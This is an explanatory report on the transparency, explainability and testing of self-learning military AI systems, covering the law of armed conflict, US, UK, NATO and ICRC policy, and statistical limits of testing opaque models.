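# Transparency and Explainability of Self-Learning Military Systems

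## What a self-learning military system is, and what it means to understand one

A self-learning military system is a weapon, vehicle or piece of software whose behaviour comes from machine learning and can change as it receives new data. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes armed forces applying machine learning to tasks from recruitment and logistics to surveillance and targeting. Most of the dispute concerns targeting. Some of these systems are decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend actions to a person who decides. Others are autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

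With either kind, the people responsible may be unable to follow how the system got from its inputs to its outputs. This is called opacity, and engineers commonly call an opaque system a "black box". Opacity comes in degrees. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts a definition of opacity as how much of a machine remains unknown.

### How a model learns from data

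The Forge, an Australian defence website, distinguishes conventional software, which follows instructions a programmer wrote, from machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data and bases its decisions on them.

Suppose that developers want a model to tell tanks from lorries in aerial photographs. They collect many photographs and label each one correctly. The model is a long formula that takes the brightness of every pixel as a number, multiplies and adds these numbers through successive layers, and produces a score for "tank" and a score for "lorry". The multipliers are the model's parameters. They start with random values, so the scores are useless at first. A training program compares the scores with the correct labels, expresses the size of the error as a single number (the loss), and works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.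 It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so that a parameter w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After many rounds, errors become rare and the developers stop the training.

No one tells the model that tanks have turrets. It may have learned to respond to turrets, to tracks, or to the kind of ground on which the tanks in the photographs stood, and reading the parameters does not settle which. Training adjusted the parameters together to reduce the average error, and each can affect the scores of many quite different images. A single parameter therefore need not correspond to a consideration that a person could state and dispute. A complex network may contain millions of parameters, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes tracing the path from an input to an output as, in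 some cases, functionally impossible. Anyone with access to the file can read every parameter value but has no translation of those values into reasons.

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) points out that close-in weapon systems, an older kind of automatic weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, identify threats mainly by an object's speed and heading. These criteria explain why the gun fired, because the object was approaching fast on a threatening course. Most of the autonomous weapons in use when Wood wrote had similarly clear targeting criteria and usually contained no AI. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without being opaque, and a decision-support system can be thoroughly opaque even if it never fires anything.

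Wood separates two sources of opacity. A system may have too many interacting functions for a person to work through, although someone with unlimited patience could do it in principle. A learned model is harder to understand, because even its designers cannot fully track what it has learned from the training data.

### When the learning happens

The word "self-learning" says nothing about when a system learns, and three quite different arrangements go under the name.

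A frozen model has already been trained, and its parameters do not change while it is in use. When a model is retrained between missions, people update it on new data, test it, and release it as a new version. A system that learns in the field changes its own behaviour during operations. Lawyers call this in situ learning, and engineers call it online learning.

Freezing a model fixes its parameters, but it does not guarantee familiar behaviour. A frozen model still has to produce an output when given a scene unlike anything in its training data, and that output may be unexpected. Freezing also does not protect a model from drift, which is a change over time in the data it receives or in the relation between those data and the right answer. If an enemy starts to cover its vehicles with a new kind of netting, the model's accuracy may fall even though its parameters have not changed. Discussions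 of "adaptive" weapons often fail to distinguish these effects from changes to the model itself. For example, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) defines adaptivity as shifts in behaviour in response to new inputs, which a frozen model can also show.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that are not immediately apparent, so Marijan wants armed forces to evaluate a system again after each update. With retraining, somebody can at least test the new version and refuse to release it. When a system learns in the field, that check is lost or has to take place during an operation. This complicates legal weapons reviews, in which a state checks that it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. It also changes the debate about opacity. Wood, who is otherwise relaxed about opaque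 systems, restricts his argument to those that do not learn in the field.

Which arrangement applies depends on the particular system, and the literature has been careless about this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and policymakers should avoid the general term as far as possible and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Two of its examples show how easily talk of "learning" can mislead. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can capture fixed targets without an operator's intervention, using an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. It did this learning before launch and from a fairly small amount of material, since the paper calculates that 800,000 frames come to less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. The German firm Helsing tested its Centaur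 software by giving it control of a Gripen fighter, with a human on board to supervise, in air combat against a piloted Gripen. Centaur uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error. Helsing advertises that the software can acquire decades of air combat experience in 24 hours, but this experience comes from virtual fights rather than real ones.

As far as public evidence shows, known military systems either stay fixed after training or are retrained by people. Ayeza Areej writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) that most AI systems learn from fixed training data and then don't change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public data for 2019 to 2024 to tabulate 26 military systems, more than half of them deployed, including the Russian Lancet munition and the American Project Maven. Their table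 gives each system's use and status but not how it learns. They indirectly support the same conclusion, however, by objecting to an influential definition of autonomous weapons that requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. They object because this definition would exclude most systems deployed now or expected soon.

States classify much about how their systems work, which weakens this inference somewhat. But autonomy alone is not evidence that a system learns in the field. Drones reportedly attacked people in Ukraine in mid-2026 without a human operator, and as Areej says, these were not cases of military AI adapting to battlefield data.

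### Transparency, explainability, traceability and predictability

Official documents often use these four words interchangeably, but a system can have one of the properties they describe and lack the others.

Transparency means that information about a system's state, design, data and limits is available to those who need it. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which concerns what a force's own operators can know about how a system functions, from external transparency, or openness towards allies, other states or the public. Governments are much more willing to promise internal transparency.

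Explainability is the capacity to give a person the reasons or factors behind a particular output or behaviour, usually after the fact. As Marijan reports, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine contrast it with "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing. They expect explanations to be most useful when there is time to examine them.

Traceability is the ability to follow a system's data, design decisions, versions and actions through its records. It requires less insight into the model than explainability does. Marijan cites an Israeli colonel who said, about one AI system, that he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process, even if he did not know what every "neuron" was doing.

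Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes it from reliability, because a failure can be predictable. A classifier that always fails in fog is unreliable there but predictable, so a commander who knows about the fault can avoid using it in those conditions. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) includes correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones in the problem of predictability, so a system that surprises its users by being right is still unpredictable.

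*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that both Marijan and Wood draw on, examines how predictability relates to understanding. It begins with the demand that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" for the second part of this demand because, in Marijan's account, the word also covers the human's capacity to understand. For example, an explanation of a model that satisfies an engineer may not help a company commander understand it.

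A system can be predictable without being understandable. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) imagines an opaque military system that works as intended across a vast range of test conditions. He argues that soldiers could reasonably call it capable and reliable, and could predict what it would do, even though nobody knew how it did it. But if nobody knows what the model was responding to when it succeeded, nobody can say with much confidence which conditions the testers did not think of will make it fail. Wood accepts that people can never be completely confident about how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment.

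Holland Michel also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability, as Marijan summarises it, is the expectation that a system will act in line with its testing or training data. Operational predictability is its users' ability to anticipate its actions. Holland Michel's example, which Wood quotes, is an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and have high technical predictability, but its users cannot know in advance exactly what it will do because they cannot know what it will find.

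Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a computer program in which every input has one fixed output. He thinks the proper question is whether people can predict what a system will do in a particular situation. This seems right for the drone, since most of the uncertainty lies in the tunnels and would affect any explorer. It is less reassuring when nobody can predict the model's response even to a scene they can describe. A system that learns in the field may also respond differently to the same situation at different times, so the answer to Wood's question can change.

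### Who needs to understand, and what they ask

Understanding is always somebody's understanding. Imagine a decision-support system that marks a lorry full of relief supplies as a missile launcher.

The system's designers ask what in the image or the training data produced the wrong label, so that they can correct it. They have days or weeks to find out. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), one problem with opacity is that engineers struggle to diagnose failures without an explanation. The designers are not always a single group. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to the integrators who have to link a system's developers with its users, and who therefore need some understanding of both groups' questions.

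Operators need to know whether to rely on the system now. They use the label "missile launcher" to make a decision that may be minutes or seconds away. A history of the training data is of little help then, but a warning that the system performs badly at this angle of sunlight could be decisive. The advocacy organisation Article 36 calls for a prohibition on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. In its view, operators must know what falls within the weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit, and how the weapon will behave in its surroundings, but they need not be programmers.

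Other stakeholders neither build nor operate the system. They include legal reviewers, investigators, legislators, and civilians who live where armed forces use it, and they ask whether its actions are justified and who is responsible for them. Legal reviewers ask this before the system enters service. The first of ten legal questions in Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Investigators must later establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made a culpable decision. Marijan thinks this requires some explainability, even if operators can do without it. Legislators and civilians may also find that the answers are secret.

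The kind of understanding these people need also depends on the system. Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, gives individual people a risk score based on data such as their phone calls, social media connections and changes of residence, and ranks them as possible targets. Wood and colleagues associate such systems with biased data, false positives, and the risk that the person deciding will accept the ranking without question. They mostly ask how reliable and predictable a missile like the Cheongeom is. An explanation of a score matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to act on it, but nobody would be reading an explanation during a missile's last seconds of flight.

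There are four competing views of what understanding requires. One is that armed forces may use force only with systems whose behaviour people can explain. Another is that testing the system and training its operators matter more than explanation. Those most worried about systems changing after release would limit or forbid learning on the battlefield, whatever explanations a system can supply. The fourth view is that a documented history of a system's data, versions and actions can substitute for an explanation of its inner workings.

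## The view that force may be used only with systems that can be explained

Supporters of this view argue that anyone who orders an attack must be able to explain why they chose that target, why they attacked at that time, and why the likely harm to civilians was acceptable. If a learned model supplied part of the answer and nobody knows what the model was responding to, part of the justification is missing. Good trial results do not fill this gap, because they show that the system is usually right about lorries and missile launchers, while the person giving the order has to justify striking a particular lorry.

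This moral argument also has a legal form, which is more exact and so easier to test. Kwik and van Engers, in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), work through the legal form from a weapon's development to the investigation of an attack. They focus mainly on armed robots rather than software that advises commanders.

### The argument from the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on attacks. Many of these rules are also customary law, so they bind states that are not party to the treaty, such as the United States.

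The rules impose duties on people. Kwik and van Engers reject proposals to hold a machine accountable, because the Geneva Conventions provide for the punishment of "persons" and a weapon is only a tool. Those who plan or order an attack therefore have the same duties whatever weapon they choose. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires them to do what is feasible beforehand to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

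These duties require foresight because people have to carry them out before they know how the attack will turn out. The Protocol compares the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" with the advantage "anticipated" from it. A commander who makes a reasonable estimate and then has bad luck has not broken the law. But the estimate has to take account of the available intelligence, the characteristics of the weapon, and anything in the surroundings that could affect its accuracy.

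Opacity can make that estimate impossible. A commander using a howitzer needs to consider conditions such as wind, visibility and distance. With a learned system, as Kwik and van Engers point out, the commander also needs to know how performance varies with the number of people and vehicles nearby, with whether they are hostile, friendly or indifferent, and with the enemy's likely attempts at deception. Someone who knows the system's general purpose may still have little idea how it will react to a crowded street at dusk, and so be unable to estimate the harm to civilians or take many useful precautions.

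The same difficulty arises earlier, in the legal weapons review. A weapon is indiscriminate, and so unlawful in itself, if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Kwik and van Engers would apply the rule to any weapon with more than a remote possibility of behaving unforeseeably. Taken literally, this is a very strict standard for a neural network, since testers cannot list every scene it might encounter. Kwik and van Engers add, however, that the law does not require perfect accuracy and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They urge states to consider what level of reliability would be acceptable but do not propose a figure.

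After an attack, states must act against violations and prosecute the most serious ones. To prevent violations from recurring, investigators need to know what went wrong, especially if other units use the same algorithm. Prosecutors need to show what the accused knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, they must generally show at least that the accused was aware that a consequence would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who could not have foreseen what an opaque system did lacks that awareness.

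Kwik and van Engers illustrate the problem with an American financial case, *US v. Coscia*. A trader used an algorithm to manipulate the market with false orders, and the court found that he intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program with that function. If he had merely asked for maximum profit and the algorithm had learned to place false orders by itself, intent would have been much harder to prove. Opacity could therefore protect designers and users from responsibility by keeping them ignorant.

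### When opacity breaks the law

Kwik and van Engers argue that a state breaks the law if a weapon's opacity prevents it from carrying out the duties just described, but not that opaque weapons are illegal as such. They find no explicit ban in the law of armed conflict and think a new treaty unlikely in the near future. They reach their conclusion only for "fully opaque" systems, which offer no degree of interpretability. In their introduction they state that such systems are inconsistent with states' obligations, but by the end they write only that an argument could be made to that effect. The cautious version fits their reasoning better, because most of it shows that opacity makes the duties harder to fulfil, and how much harder depends on the system and where it operates.

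Much depends on what "fully opaque" means. Kwik and van Engers assess the opacity of the whole system, because people may be able to interpret each model in a system and still not understand what the models will do together. They also cite the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who calls a system a strong black box if it is completely opaque and a weak one if people can at least roughly rank the importance of its variables.

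Kwik and van Engers set a modest standard for commanders. It would be unrealistic to expect anyone to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, and few commanders have the expertise. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. Kwik and van Engers think it would probably be enough to know how the surroundings and the commander's own instructions influence the system's behaviour, without knowing what happens in between.

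This requirement is much weaker than the view's usual wording suggests. People can learn a lot about how a system's inputs affect its outputs by testing it with different inputs, so a system that has passed a competent weapons review should not be fully opaque in this sense. Developers have the heavier burden, since Kwik and van Engers want them to build in interpretability from the start, use it to look for weaknesses, and pass the results on to commanders, if necessary as rules about when not to use the weapon.

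Their example of a failure to do this is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them. The example supports telling operators about a system's faults, but it does not show that the developers had to find those faults by explaining a model rather than by testing it more thoroughly.

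Kwik and van Engers accept that interpretability can reduce performance, and that a better-performing weapon might save more lives. If so, requiring interpretability could lead to some of the civilian deaths it is supposed to prevent. They leave the right balance open, but insist that a state may not give up all interpretability for performance.

The case for explaining single outputs is stronger with decision-support systems, because a person chooses the target and must, under the Protocol, do everything feasible to verify that it is not civilian. An unexplained risk score is of limited help, since an analyst cannot tell whether it rests on yesterday's surveillance or on a phone number that now belongs to someone else. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly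 because of outdated data. Whether or not AI had a part in choosing that target, an analyst who could see the source and date of the label would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake. This would have required a good record of the data rather than an explanation of a neural network's computation.

### What official texts require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", as appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Under this wording, the relevant personnel must be able to explain the technologies and data sources, but the weapon does not have to produce explanations. The clause does not specify who these personnel are or how good their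 explanation must be.

A separate clause covers the interface, which trained operators must find readily understandable. It should make clear, for example, which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements are close to what the National Academies call display transparency. An operator with such an interface might know that a weapon was tracking a vehicle, and how to stop the weapon, without knowing why it had picked that vehicle.

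The same directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of these is that AI should be "traceable", which the department defines more broadly than usual to cover understanding as well as records. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how to operate it, and the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be open to audit.

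The directive applies only to weapon systems. Software that only ranks possible targets may therefore fall outside it, although the ethical principles cover the department's AI in general. This gap is awkward because it leaves out the systems for which explanations of single outputs are most useful.

NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in its 2021 AI strategy. Despite its name, the principle calls only for applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources, procedures and validation. It does not entitle an operator to the reason for a particular output.

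The UK Ministry of Defence prefers the word "understanding". Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to provide ways for them to do so. How much a person must understand depends on the job, but may include the system's purpose, the environments in which it should not be used, and how it can fail. The ministry acknowledges that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully. In those cases, it accepts being able to audit either the systems or their outputs to the satisfaction of those accountable for them.

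The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further in one respect by seeking a legal prohibition. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Because this condition concerns effects, a commander might meet it by explaining how the weapon's target profile and the objects in the area led to a particular strike, without being able to trace the computation inside the model.

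None of these texts clearly requires a reason for every individual decision, even where they use the word "explainable". The UK principle comes fairly close by mentioning outputs, as does the ICRC position by requiring that people can explain a weapon's effects. The US and NATO principles concern general understanding of a system and how it was made. Making an explanation of each decision a condition of using force would therefore go beyond current official policy.

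### Whether US policy still contains these requirements

The future of Directive 3000.09 is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. In July Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

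It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's guidance on responsible AI in October. The most recent guidance in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an AI strategy from January. But the review was not about the weapons directive, so this is only weak evidence that the directive had not been updated. The 2023 directive is the latest version whose wording is known.

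The memorandum gives some indication of what an update might emphasise. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines all four words without mentioning explanation. "Controllability", for instance, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and for staff training on what AI can and cannot do. It allows officials to keep the directive's transparency clauses but does not require them to.

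The January strategy is less supportive of such clauses. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also called itself since September 2025, wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Its strategy treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive its transparency clauses too. Under "Responsible AI", the strategy calls for models without ideological tuning and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. It does not mention explainability or traceability. However, the department has not formally withdrawn the 2020 ethical principles, and GAO still describes responsible AI as the way the department puts them into practice.

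At least one recent rule still requires traceability. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction applies to AI as a programming tool, so it does not require anyone to explain how a weapon identifies a target.

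Even before these changes, the department was struggling to carry out its own policy. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a plan for responsible AI that contains 64 efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of them incomplete in April 2026, and that the office responsible had filled only three of its ten posts. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four of the ten AI projects GAO surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, since the department has more than 300 projects, and some of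 the ten were at an early stage. The questions also did not measure whether anyone could explain the systems. Still, the answers suggest that a principle can remain official policy without shaping what engineers have to build.

Pentagon officials answer such concerns mainly by pointing to human involvement. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not an operator in the loop, and sets out how senior officials can approve autonomous weapon systems. An operator can also be in the loop and understand very little. The operator's role may shrink, too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) reports that targeting doctrine revised in April envisages AI initiating actions while a human monitors them. If that happens, operators will have to gain most of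 their understanding before the mission, because they will have little time to read an explanation during it.

Congress might put some requirements into law, where the Pentagon's board could not waive them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. A separate provision listed by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the department to notify Congress of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and give its reasons. These measures would give legislators more information about the department's decisions, but they would not give operators any explanation.

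### Whether the law requires reasons or only predictions

The wording of the Protocol seems to count against this view, because "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage refer to what an attack will do. Gunners have never needed to know why a shell follows its path, as long as they have a table showing where it will land. Wood defends opaque but well-tested systems on similar grounds.

The best reply is that people need to know why a system behaves as it does to predict what it will do in untested conditions. The gunner's table is useful partly because engineers know how air density, temperature and muzzle velocity affect a shell's path, so they can calculate where it will land at combinations of range and weather that nobody has tested. Without some knowledge of what a learned model relies on, they have no comparable basis for predictions beyond the tests.

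Suppose a model tells tanks from lorries correctly in 3,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the probability of a perfect score would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 0.001. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model makes fewer than one error per thousand, but only in scenes like those in the trials. If every tank in the trials stood on sand and every lorry on a road, the model may simply have learned to recognise sand. The estimated error rate would then not apply to a relief lorry that has driven off the road into the desert, which the model might take for a tank. An engineer who discovered that the model relied on sand could predict this mistake without testing for it.

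This matters more in war than in most other settings, because the enemy looks for conditions in which the system fails, and civilians behave in ways that testers did not plan for.

The reply has limits. An explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour only if it is true of the model and identifies something the model relies on generally. Knowing why the model labelled one vehicle correctly may not help anyone predict what it will do later. Testers might also have found the fault without any explanation if they had thought of putting lorries on sand. And a commander can reduce the need to predict behaviour in new conditions by using a system only where the conditions are familiar. Kwik and van Engers mention the Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle that operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and fairly static. A weapon meant to search an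 unfamiliar city is much harder to restrict in this way.

The law requires adequate foresight before an attack, and knowing the reasons for a system's behaviour is one way to get it. These reasons matter more the further the conditions of use differ from the test conditions, and they may add little for a system used only in thoroughly tested conditions.

After an unlawful attack, it is harder to avoid asking why the system acted as it did, because the state has to prevent a repetition and investigators have to find out who was at fault. Even then, Kwik and van Engers accept that a user may be unable to correct the cause of a failure and must then withdraw the weapon. A state that cannot find the cause and is unwilling to stop using the weapon has no obvious way to meet its obligation to prevent a repetition.

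## The view that testing and training matter more than explanation

A commander can accept the duty to foresee what a weapon will do and still doubt that this foresight requires an explanation of how the weapon works. Supporters of this view would rely on thorough testing and on training particular people to work with a particular system. Wood made a detailed case for it in 2024. He recommends explanation methods to engineers but worries that armed forces will expect too much of these methods in battle.

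### Wood's argument

Wood starts with autonomous weapons that contain no AI, such as close-in weapon systems and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals typical of radar stations and jammers. Users need to know when these weapons are likely to go wrong, and weapons training already teaches this. Wood sees no reason why soldiers should also be able to design or repair them.

Other weapons do contain AI, but it is often simple enough for people to understand without special methods. Even when it is not, the opacity may do little harm. Wood gives the example of AI that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has developed to fly fighters in dogfights. It is almost certainly opaque, but a jet in close air combat is much less likely to attack the wrong target than a weapon searching a town. This part of the argument does not apply well to a decision-support system such as Lavender,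 which picks out people as possible targets.

That leaves opaque systems whose mistakes could kill the wrong people. If such a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations at the time. Reading them beforehand would not solve the problem, because the weapon's decisions may depend on the angle, light and temperature at which it detects each object. A list of explanations for every combination would be too long to use, and a shortened list might leave out the combination that occurs.

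If a person can approve or override the weapon's decisions, that person can read an explanation but has very little time to do so. A short explanation may omit the factor the system misjudged, or may mislead, as heatmaps of an image classifier's reasoning sometimes do. A full one may take too long to read and require training in computer science. This objection depends on the task, however. Someone defending a ship against missiles has seconds, while an analyst planning a strike may have hours.

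Wood also thinks that good explanations could do harm. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on a similar system could use the one being explained, or that anyone who read the explanations attentively could supervise it. They might treat explainability as a formality before deployment and neglect the close training that he considers more important. He presents this as a risk and offers no data on how often it happens, so experiments with operators would be a better way to settle the question.

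### Handlers and their dogs

Wood wants armed forces to think of the people who work with opaque systems as handlers rather than users. He compares the systems to combat assault dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a well-trained dog is generally predictable, especially to its own handler. An animal psychologist may know more than the handler about why dogs behave as they do, but be worse at predicting what this particular dog will do. The handler also knows when the dog is likely to misbehave and can keep it out of those situations. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible if things go wrong.

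Wood illustrates the point with his dog, Buddy, whose sniffing he divides into six kinds. Buddy sniffs a little faster and more frantically when he knows there is food nearby than when he is hoping for some. Wood could tell a stranger this, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. In the same way, an explanation from a military system may mean little to someone who has not watched it work.

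The comparison is useful, but a neural network may not give the kind of warning that Buddy does. His behaviour changes before he gets to the food, which gives Wood time to put him on a lead. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes many learned models as brittle, meaning that a change in the input too small for a person to notice can produce a very different output. A handler will not learn to spot such changes, even with long experience of the system.

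The other problem is retraining. According to the guidebook, a model's performance changes every time it is retrained, and developers generally cannot predict how or by how much. A handler who knew the old version well may therefore have to learn some of the new one's behavior from scratch. Machines are easier to learn about than dogs in one respect, because every copy of a frozen model has the same parameters. What one handler learns about a missile's model should apply to thousands of other missiles that use it, provided that their sensors and other components also match.

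Wood leaves out learning in the field to keep his argument simple, so it covers only frozen models. He accepts that such learning can cause much deeper unpredictability. A handler can use past experience to predict a system's behaviour only if the system stays roughly the same.

Wood ends with a disaster that he argues was not caused by opacity. The American cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis combat system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. People could in principle have understood everything Aegis did. Wood attributes the mistake to failures of teamwork between the crew and the system and between units. But in the account he quotes, the causes include a poor human–machine interface as well as overconfidence in the system. A poor interface is a failure of transparency, so the case also supports giving operators clear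 information about what a system is doing. It is limited as evidence about learned models, since Aegis was hard to follow because of its complexity.

### What a clean test record proves

If nobody can explain a system, confidence in it has to come largely from tests. The calculation for 3,000 error-free trials of the tank classifier works for any number n of independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

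(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Live tests of expensive weapons can't easily reach such numbers. Twenty missile firings without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Running a model on stored images is far cheaper, but the images have to be independent. A film of 30,000 frames lasts less than 21 minutes at cinema speed. If it shows one tank crossing one field, a model that recognises the tank in the first frame will probably recognise it in the second, so the film is closer to a single trial than to 30,000.

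The bound is also an average over the conditions in the tests. Suppose that 1% of the 30,000 images show scenes at dusk. The model has passed only 300 trials at dusk, so its failure rate there could be as high as 1%. This is consistent with an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, because dusk is rare in the tests. But a unit that uses the system only at dusk should plan for a 1% failure rate.

Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the version the testers examined. If developers release a retrained model every 30 days, testers need 1,000 independent trials a day to establish the same bound for each version. They can save effort by running the new model on the old images. However, if the developers have seen those images or keep adjusting the model until it passes, a clean score no longer shows how the model will perform on new images.

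Testing is still useful, and it can show that a system is bad much more quickly than it can show that one is very good. But Wood's well-tested opaque system needs an enormous number of varied trials if its failures are to be both rare and foreseeable. Kwik and van Engers do not settle how reliable a weapon must be to be lawful, so testers have no agreed number of trials after which they could stop.

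### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Department of Defense guidebook advises government teams that test systems during development. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists it under February 2025 and shows no newer edition through April 2026. The guidebook describes traditional comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include opacity, sensitivity to small changes, the number of parameters and a complicated dependence on training data. These factors, along with frequent changes to systems, make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

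The guidebook compares learned models with aircraft, whose performance usually changes smoothly with altitude and speed. Engineers can therefore test an aircraft at a few points and estimate what happens in between. They also know from physics where to expect an abrupt change, such as near the speed of sound. They usually have no theory for predicting where a learned model's performance will change abruptly. The model's failures may be scattered among conditions in which it otherwise works well, rather than at the edges of those conditions. Standard statistical methods that estimate performance between test points therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

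The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use adversarial search, in which a program chooses each test based on the result of the last and gradually finds inputs that make the model fail. Testers still need random trials to estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because adversarial search deliberately picks difficult cases.

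Designers can also limit the damage from failures that nobody finds. With runtime assurance, a monitor checks the learned model during use and switches to a simpler, more dependable one if the situation looks unfamiliar or the output looks unreliable. Testers must then also check the monitor, the backup and the switching. The guidebook also advises armed forces to introduce systems gradually, monitor them continuously and set performance thresholds that trigger intervention. They should keep test teams and equipment available after a system enters service, since a changed model may need testing again.

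Simulation could supply many more trials, including dangerous ones. But in early 2025 the guidebook described simulations as not yet ready for testing AI in the context of a mission. A test in a poor simulation shows little about how the model performs outside it.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. It took effect in December 2024, and its present status is uncertain. One of its main safeguards is an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data, must include some examples unlike any in the training data, and should grow over time. Test plans must state how often developers train the model and whether they do so during the tests. Programme managers must define what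 will trigger new tests after a system enters service, and testers must support timely detection of drift and the ability to restore an earlier version.

The manual includes both explanation and prediction in testing. It requires testers to consider interpretability, defined as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions, and to assess how well users can predict the system's actions and react to unexpected ones. Armed forces could use such prediction assessments to check Wood's claim directly, by asking experienced handlers and newcomers to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar scenes.

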